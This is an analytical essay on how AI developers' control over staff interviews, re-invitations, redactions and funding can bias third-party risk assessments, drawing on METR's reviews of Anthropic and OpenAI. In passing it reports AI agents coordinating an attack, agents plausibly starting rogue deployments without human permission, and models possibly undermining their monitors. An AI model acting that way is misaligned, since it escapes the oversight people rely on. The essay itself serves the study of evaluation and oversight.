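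METR also wanted to test the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak reassurance, because one person can easily miss an error that others would have spotted.

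Evaluators could not verify some of the important information that developers gave them. Anthropic gave METR estimates of "effective compute", which express how much computation a model would have needed to reach its performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimates helped show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic's staff explained how they had calculated the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them. Anthropic also removed the estimates from the public report, which METR thought appropriate even though it considered them material to its assessment.

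Staff advice also helped persuade METR not to test Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of model misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR concluded that the test would reveal little because the monitors targeted other kinds of behaviour. The advice may well have been right, but it left METR with one less piece of evidence that did not come from Anthropic.

METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, some of which were new. Anthropic had changed its report to address many of METR's objections. Such a count could also fall because an assessor accepts the developer's view without good reason, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts to check whether this happened. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for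 confidential information, but METR says this did not change its conclusions or tone.

### Written answers in early 2026

The next year, METR made comparison easier by publishing two versions of its reviews, one for Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one for the revised report. It recommended that readers use the first version.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other internal material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

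METR's May review dealt with a different danger, that AI could automate research and development (R&D) fast enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6, partly because of a survey of its staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about the report and on internal documents.

METR concluded that the survey was little use for judging the risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A small survey can easily miss something that only a minority of staff have noticed.

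Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as negative. Assessors find this sort of mistake by reading the responses, and interviews with the survey's organisers might never have revealed it.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field, supported it. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it, and six months later published evidence that this was happening.

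### Two days that became six

To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI's premises with a colleague from Redwood Research. They planned to stay from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July 2026, but ended up spending six days there over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

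The evaluators' first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to answer these and run more experiments. In their second draft, they noted that the data were incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI gave them a broader set of transcripts.

The third visit also corrected a misreading. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the AI agents' messages, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' large projects. It was actually the name of an agent that had helped to organise the others. If the investigators had finished after two days, they would probably have published this error, with a poorer understanding of the gaps in their data.

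Writing a draft between visits may have been as useful as the extra days. The investigators learned what they did not understand, and could give OpenAI's staff specific questions to answer and data to find. But the additional visits depended on OpenAI being willing to invite them again when its staff were unusually busy.

The data still omitted a small fraction of the agents' communication, and the investigators could not explain why many agents had stopped at about the same time on 12 July. The material was also too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

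Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. After feedback from OpenAI, they made corrections and also changed some of the emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their account is a rare first-hand description of a motive for softening reports that researchers have had to infer in the case of stock analysts.

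### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious use of staff access so far is its study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

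METR obtained benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and unpublished analyses. In a description quoted by thezvi, METR says it conducted about 15 interviews, which covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones. It worked most closely with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. They met with METR frequently, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work.

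METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, as if a score that had been rising by 10 points a year began rising by 19. Brinsa and Lorica (2026) both point out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the data give quite different answers.

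| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Brinsa |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | thezvi |

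The 95 per cent range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR's team did not entirely agree on the result, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

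### What the staff added

The benchmark scores show an acceleration but not its cause. METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply been increasing the computing power for training faster than before, but it had to rely partly on staff to assess other explanations. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

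METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews gave METR plausible causes to investigate but could not show how much each contributed. A researcher can tell from experience that experiments have become quicker to set up, but not what the company would have achieved without her new colleagues.

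More detailed information had a clearer effect on METR's view of what could hold back progress even if AI did more of the research, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. In the end, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment because its understanding had changed several times as more detail arrived.

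An assessor who left after three weeks might therefore have published a different conclusion about bottlenecks, perhaps with more confidence. This is a good argument for long access, but also a reason to doubt the final conclusion, because a view that has changed several times may change again. Readers cannot judge how likely that is, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

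Relying on two researchers was probably efficient for METR, because they knew where the data were and what the numbers meant. But if they had misunderstood something, the error could have affected the data they collected, their analyses and their comments on METR's draft. Interviews with 15 people would correct such an error only if some of the others had understood the matter correctly.

It is hard to guess which way staff might have leaned. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But in September its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about whether his own company was slowing down. Individual researchers may also be proud of their work, or worried about where it is leading.

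### What METR had expected

The study seems to have changed some minds at METR. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

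Not all of METR's staff were surprised. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) had estimated that AI coding tools alone more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagreed. His estimate is of researchers' output, not of how quickly Anthropic's models improve.

Conversations with staff may explain only a small part of this change of mind. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, and another of about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. The new figure of 1.9 includes additional internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

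The internal models mattered more than the small rise from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still believe Anthropic had made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. The scores of later, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. METR could have learned this from a spreadsheet of scores, if it trusted them. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models to test them itself.

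Internal documents also showed that what Anthropic had told the public differed from what it believed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

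The figure of 1.97 is consistent with the public report's "not yet" 2, but a reader of that report would probably not have guessed that it was so close. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

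### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

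ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but it applies most strongly to whatever is driving the acceleration, so Anthropic is least willing to publish the facts that matter most.

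METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to weigh it. Another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying they have to do so "much more than would be ideal".

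The redactions probably damage the estimate of pace less than the explanation for it. The published benchmark analyses give a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, close to METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, but outsiders have little evidence for checking the claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is near.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In October, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The 12-fold figure came mainly from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

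It may seem absurd that people can be 12 times as productive while the company advances only twice as fast. But both figures could be correct, because they measure different things. Imagine a research project that takes ten weeks, of which staff spend five working and five waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their five weeks shrink to about three days. The waiting still takes five weeks, so the project as a whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the original time by a factor s, then

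overall speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

With s = 12 and p at 52 per cent, the overall speed-up is 1.9. A project that spent half its time waiting could go only twice as fast, even if the staff's work took no time.

This formula is too pessimistic if researchers can use the time they save to design better experiments or run several projects at once. Economists often describe such a situation with a formula in which people and equipment partly substitute for each other:

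pace = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ.

Here L is the amount of effective research labour, K is the computing power for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much labour matters. If L grows 12-fold and K stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 12ᵃ, which is 1.9 when a is 0.26.

The poll is weak evidence of the company's pace, because the result of the same formula depends heavily on a. A 12-fold gain in productivity makes progress about 1.5 times as fast if a is 0.16, and about 3 times as fast if a is 0.44. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they would also have been consistent with many other results.

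Staff may also work faster with AI without producing much more of value. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The extra work is often less useful, as when someone makes three charts in the time one used to take but needs only the first.

People also tend to use AI for the tasks it does best. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 session records from seven of its technical staff who used Anthropic's coding tool in January. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but applied only to tasks that staff had given the tool.

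Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's estimate relies on this increase and assumes that each line of code is as good as before. If half of an engineer's time goes to other work that the code depends on, the amount of useful code can at most double. An eightfold increase would then mean either that the other work limits engineers less than this or that much of the code adds little.

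### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

The 12-fold figure could also be too high. Colleagues may see one another's emoji votes, enthusiasts may be more likely to vote, and a few very high answers can raise the average. For example, if eight people answer 5 and two answer 40, the average is 12.

A METR trial in early 2025 is the best-known evidence that people misjudge the help they get from AI. Experienced programmers worked on open-source software, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they used it.

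This result no longer applies to current AI tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that newer models did speed programmers up. But in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the data from METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, had become unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It also could not accurately measure how long people spent on a task when they were supervising several AI agents at once.

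When METR asked, 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore believes the trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, since it misses the tasks where AI helps most. Although participants had judged their own speed poorly in the first trial, they knew best which tasks they had left out of the second, and their answers revealed a bias in the measurements.

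An assessor questioning a developer's staff can separate reports of what they did from estimates of how much AI speeds them up. An engineer can usually say which tests she skipped or which tool she used, for example. To estimate the speedup, she has to imagine doing the same work without AI, and she has less and less recent experience of that.

The programmers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, which is also too small an error to explain the gap between 12 and 1.9. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true gain would still be more than eightfold. Either they exaggerated much more, which is possible in an emoji poll, or most of the gap comes from the difference between personal productivity and the company's progress.

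Hearing about earlier studies may also influence people's answers. In METR's May survey, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. This could have made them more accurate or merely more cautious, but either way colleagues' estimates are not independent.

Outsiders had raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, in which staff reported that Mythos made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for a third party to survey or interview employees, managers and company leaders, and recommended focusing on people who understand the question in detail. METR's 15 interviews partly met this request. Managers could be a useful check on employees' reports because they see how many projects a team finishes, but they may share the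 team's enthusiasm, and they do not know how many projects it would have finished without AI.

### Cases without a comparison

Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about training pressure and corrected it after a follow-up question. This one case is enough to show, without a control group, that developers' first answers are not always right and that further questions sometimes help. The cases also show how the improvement came about, which would be useful to anyone planning another assessment.

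These cases cannot show how often access to staff improves an assessment. METR can describe only the mistakes it has noticed. If staff convinced it of something false, the case would look like a success in its report. Nearly all the cases also involve one assessor and one developer, Anthropic, which agreed to cooperate, while a company with more to hide might have refused.

METR's autumn review of Anthropic's research risks was more informative than its spring review, which relied on written answers. The many conversations METR also had with staff in the autumn could explain the difference, but so could having far more data, having more time, or changes in the models.

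The developer's agreement is also weak evidence that METR was right. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but METR had formed them using data and explanations from his company. Later public models may provide a better check on the estimated pace, but they won't show how much of it was due to AI, or whether METR would have made the same estimate without talking to anyone at the company.

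The assessors believe that access helped. Wijk and colleagues write that the broader data from their return visits "greatly strengthened" the scientific value of their report, and they are well placed to know what they learned. But they are also estimating how much worse their work would have been without that help, and the programmers in METR's first trial got that kind of question wrong.

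## How can selective or uneven access distort an AI assessment?

METR and Redwood Research were able to fix mistakes in their draft on the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them back. AI developers usually decide who may assess them, which employees assessors meet and whether assessors can return. These decisions can bias an assessment even when every employee answers truthfully. Evaluators have proposed remedies, but most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other fields.

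### When the developer picks the interviewees

Suppose that 10 people work on a developer's monitor, 3 of them know about a serious fault in it, and the assessor has time for 3 interviews. If she draws the names at random, the chance that she meets nobody who knows is

7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 0.29.

If the developer picks the interviewees, the assessor can miss all three people who know about the fault every time, even if the developer isn't hiding anything. A manager may send the people who are best at explaining the monitor, and they may work on other parts of it. The next assessor will probably meet the same people and learn no more about the fault than the first. If the interviewees were drawn at random for each assessor, the chance that two assessors would both miss everyone who knows would be only about 9 per cent.

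Random interviews can waste time on people who have little to say, but an assessor can combine them with interviews the developer chooses. Suppose the developer's three choices know nothing about the fault. If the assessor then draws two more people at random from the other seven, she will miss everyone who knows about it 29 per cent of the time, the same as if she had drawn three people from all ten. Drawing a third person from the seven lowers this to 11 per cent. The developer can therefore choose some interviewees without doing much damage, as long as the assessor can add her own. However, she needs a complete staff list to draw from, and only the developer can supply it.

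Asking for volunteers, as METR did at Anthropic in 2025, takes the choice away from managers. But volunteers may differ from their colleagues, for instance by having stronger opinions.

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may meet, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. A developer with both powers could reject the evaluator most likely to ask for an inconvenient interview. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter asking developers to allow "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". The letter does not specify who decides which staff are relevant, so a developer could arguably comply while choosing the staff itself.

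The argument for choosing interviewees at random is based mainly on arithmetic, although research on earnings calls shows that choosing the audience can keep bad news out of a conversation. The Gujarat experiment selected auditors at random, but not the people they spoke to.

### Staff who are afraid to speak

Interviewing employees who know about a fault helps only if they mention it. If each of the three employees who know about the fault would mention it only half the time, the chance that three random interviews reveal nothing rises from 29 to 60 per cent. Fear also biases the answers in the developer's favour, because employees risk little by sharing good news.

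In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

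According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote in his own post that OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, without details. But he believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

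OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told the US public radio network NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the details, which it says it generally keeps private in employment matters. METR declined to comment.

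Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI said the problem went "beyond" work with evaluators, which suggests that this work was part of it. The dispute may therefore be partly about which information the researchers were free to share. Other employees have to guess what they may share, and the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on thezvi, quotes the letter in which the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

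Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand information from someone in a dispute with OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage staff from speaking, because employees who don't know those reasons may fear the same treatment.

### Private conversations and corroboration

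Private interviews are the obvious remedy, but developers want some supervision. Formal conversations between Apollo and OpenAI staff must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, adds that developers and evaluators have discussed having employees observe embedded teams.

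Observers at staff interviews can help protect trade secrets, and interview records make an assessor's reasoning easier to check, but both make it riskier for an employee to criticise the company. An assessor could keep the full record herself and give the developer only a list of topics. If someone on a 10-person monitoring team told her about a fault, she could also interview all 10 members so that managers cannot work out from her calendar who it was.

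Corroboration can protect employees as well as improve accuracy. If an engineer mentions the batch tool and the assessor then finds its traffic in a server log, she can cite the log and leave the engineer out of her report. This won't always hide the source. It also doesn't reveal what employees withhold, because the assessor can only corroborate what someone has told her or what she has found herself.

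### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their letter, reprinted in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*, asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board and regulators.

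California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

However, this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects what they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not what they tell outside evaluators. The engineer who tells an assessor about the batch tool over lunch would probably not be protected, because she only uses the model for experiments and is speaking to an outside evaluator. The exemption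 also might not count as a substantial danger.

A developer could close this gap itself by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions in good faith. The evaluators' open letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. Evidence from finance suggests that this omission matters, since executives who stopped taking calls from critical analysts seem to have deterred others from criticising. Employees have more to lose than analysts because the company pays their salaries.

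### Evaluators who need another invitation

Evaluators can also hold back, as METR described unusually openly in its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026). METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

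Each company could silently leave the project at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Silent withdrawals can distort results even if every published sentence is true. Suppose six companies join a similar study, and their monitors cover 95, 90, 85, 80, 60 and 50 per cent of internal use. The average is about 77 per cent. If the two worst leave, it rises to 87.5 per cent, and readers never learn that anyone left. The option to leave also gives companies leverage even if they stay, because the assessor knows that an unwelcome draft could lead a company to withdraw.

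METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

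Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normally good practice. It creates a bias only if equally weak favourable claims stay in, and METR does not say whether it applied the same standard to those. The redactions are harder to judge because METR mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

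METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It has some grounds for this, because the companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before planned publication. After they saw it, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. But METR's confidence doesn't show how much the pressures affected it, since people are poor judges of their own bias.

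An evaluator who is new to a developer has even more reason to be agreeable. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluation firms while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. A firm that hopes to publish without approval later might hold back its harshest findings until then. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

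Some evaluators may also hope for a job with the developer they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard because its question to evaluators covers only simultaneous work for the developer or its direct competitors. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment of the company, but METR could still correctly answer "No". METR did disclose the talks, so readers could take them into account.

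The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule for evaluators would cover recent employment and consulting, though it would need a separate question about job offers. Even then, as Bak-Coleman argues, the rule could not address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. To reduce that pressure, developers could agree to several assessments in advance and give up the right to cancel them over an unfavourable finding. Announcing all participants at the start would prevent any from dropping out unnoticed.

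### Who pays the evaluators

The open letter's signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, say that developers should not own or govern evaluation organisations or do other significant business with them. They also oppose payments that depend on the findings, and want funding to continue even when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator conflicts with the condition on commercial ties. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, so it may be more independent than a small firm with a single client. But a critical report could damage the joint business.

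Developers have few outside evaluations to draw on. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Of these, 68 per cent were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same evaluators often worked for several developers, and some received money from developers they helped assess.

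Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. A central fund could pay them instead, as in the Gujarat experiment, but that experiment changed too many things at once to show how well a fund alone would work.

Donors may have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1 for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also argues that many of the forum's 12 member organisations are closely connected through shared funders, board members and former industry staff. Many grew with money from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned partly with the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

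These connections could bias findings in either direction, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Donors with shares in a developer would gain from a favourable report, while donors who consider AI extremely dangerous may prefer to support evaluators who agree with them. Evaluators with the same donors and similar backgrounds may also make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

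Competitors can also bias an assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not rule out the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

An evaluator with independent funding can afford to lose a developer's business but still needs its goodwill, because the developer can refuse access. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic still had the chance to review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text.

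### Why the more open developer can look worse

Suppose two developers each have 10 hidden problems. One lets the assessor talk to anyone, and she finds 6. The other offers a few approved interviews, and she finds 2. The open developer appears to have three times as many problems, although both have the same number. Even if the closed developer had 25 problems, the assessor would find only 5 at the same rate, and that developer would still look better.

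If readers knew that the assessor had found 60 per cent of the problems at one company and 20 per cent at the other, they could correct for the difference. Two assessors who search separately can sometimes estimate these rates. Suppose the first finds 6 problems and the second finds 5, including 3 that the first also found. The second has found half of the problems that the first found, so she may have found about half of all the problems, which would make the total about 10. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

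The method fails if both assessors see the same restricted material. If the closed developer shows them only records that reveal the same 2 problems, they will agree perfectly and estimate that only 2 exist. Their agreement is informative only if they talk to different people and use different records.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* relied on unequal information about the companies it assessed. At Anthropic, a staff member had separately started a collaboration in which an embedded team tested the company's defences by trying to get past them. METR included findings from this exercise alongside what Anthropic had shared for the risk assessment. Because the extra testing could have made Anthropic look worse, METR reasonably avoided direct comparisons, but this made the report less helpful to readers who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

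Unfair comparisons also give developers a reason to restrict access. If extra interviews can only lower a company's ranking, its managers will approve fewer of them. An assessor could reduce this problem by asking the same questions and spending the same number of days and random interviews at each company. She could compare the companies on those results alone and report anything she learned from extra access separately. In the example, the shared procedure might reveal 2 problems at each developer, and the report could then list the other 4 as problems found because the open developer cooperated more.

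Under the same access rules, auditors could still learn more about some developers than others, because a company that writes everything down reveals more in a given number of days than one that settles things in conversation. A low common standard might also encourage open developers to offer less. Regulation FD, the US rule against selective disclosure, made analysts' access to information more equal partly by taking private guidance away from those who had it. For AI, common rules would work better as a minimum that developers are free to exceed.

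The open letter asks all frontier developers to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as highly privileged employees. This would be a high minimum, but developers don't have to accept it. The White House accord is also voluntary and does not specify how independent evaluations should work.

### What a clean report is worth

Access also differs between assessors of the same developer. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's four assessors have very different amounts of time and access. Outsiders whom no developer invites may have less than any of them. In March 2024, more than 100 experts complained in an open letter that developers' terms and conditions were restricting independent safety research, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024).

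Differences in access affect how much a report that finds no problems should reassure readers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's model sometimes works against its safeguards. If it does, an assessor with broad access would find evidence of this four times in five, while one with narrow access would find it one time in ten. If the first assessor finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls to 17 per cent, but if the second finds nothing, it falls only to 47 per cent. Both could truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model works against its safeguards", although the first assessor's statement would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't.

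Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December 2026 is partly about selective access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell exactly what Apollo is missing.

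One claim Apollo is supposed to check is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use. Training records can't settle this, because a model may behave differently once employees start using it. The safety group Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. This would be less satisfying than a report that found no problems, but it would mislead readers much less.

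The simplest remedy is to publish what the assessor could and could not see. Apollo Research calls its right to do so "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. METR tries to mark where in its reviews non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it also listed the internal material it had seen.

A good statement of access would also cover how many people the assessor interviewed, who chose them, whether anyone else was present and which requests the developer refused. An assessor with little access could then narrow the conclusion to match, and one with more could drop some caveats. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the access and analysis behind the *Frontier Risk Report* allowed METR to set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This shows that access made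 METR more confident, but not that its estimate was more accurate.

Readers may also ignore such statements, as investors seem to have ignored companies' choice of friendly questioners on earnings calls. An assessor can make the limits of her assessment harder to overlook by stating them in the same sentence as the finding. "We found no attempts to evade the monitor in the one training run we examined" is harder to misread than an unqualified verdict with a list of restrictions in an appendix.
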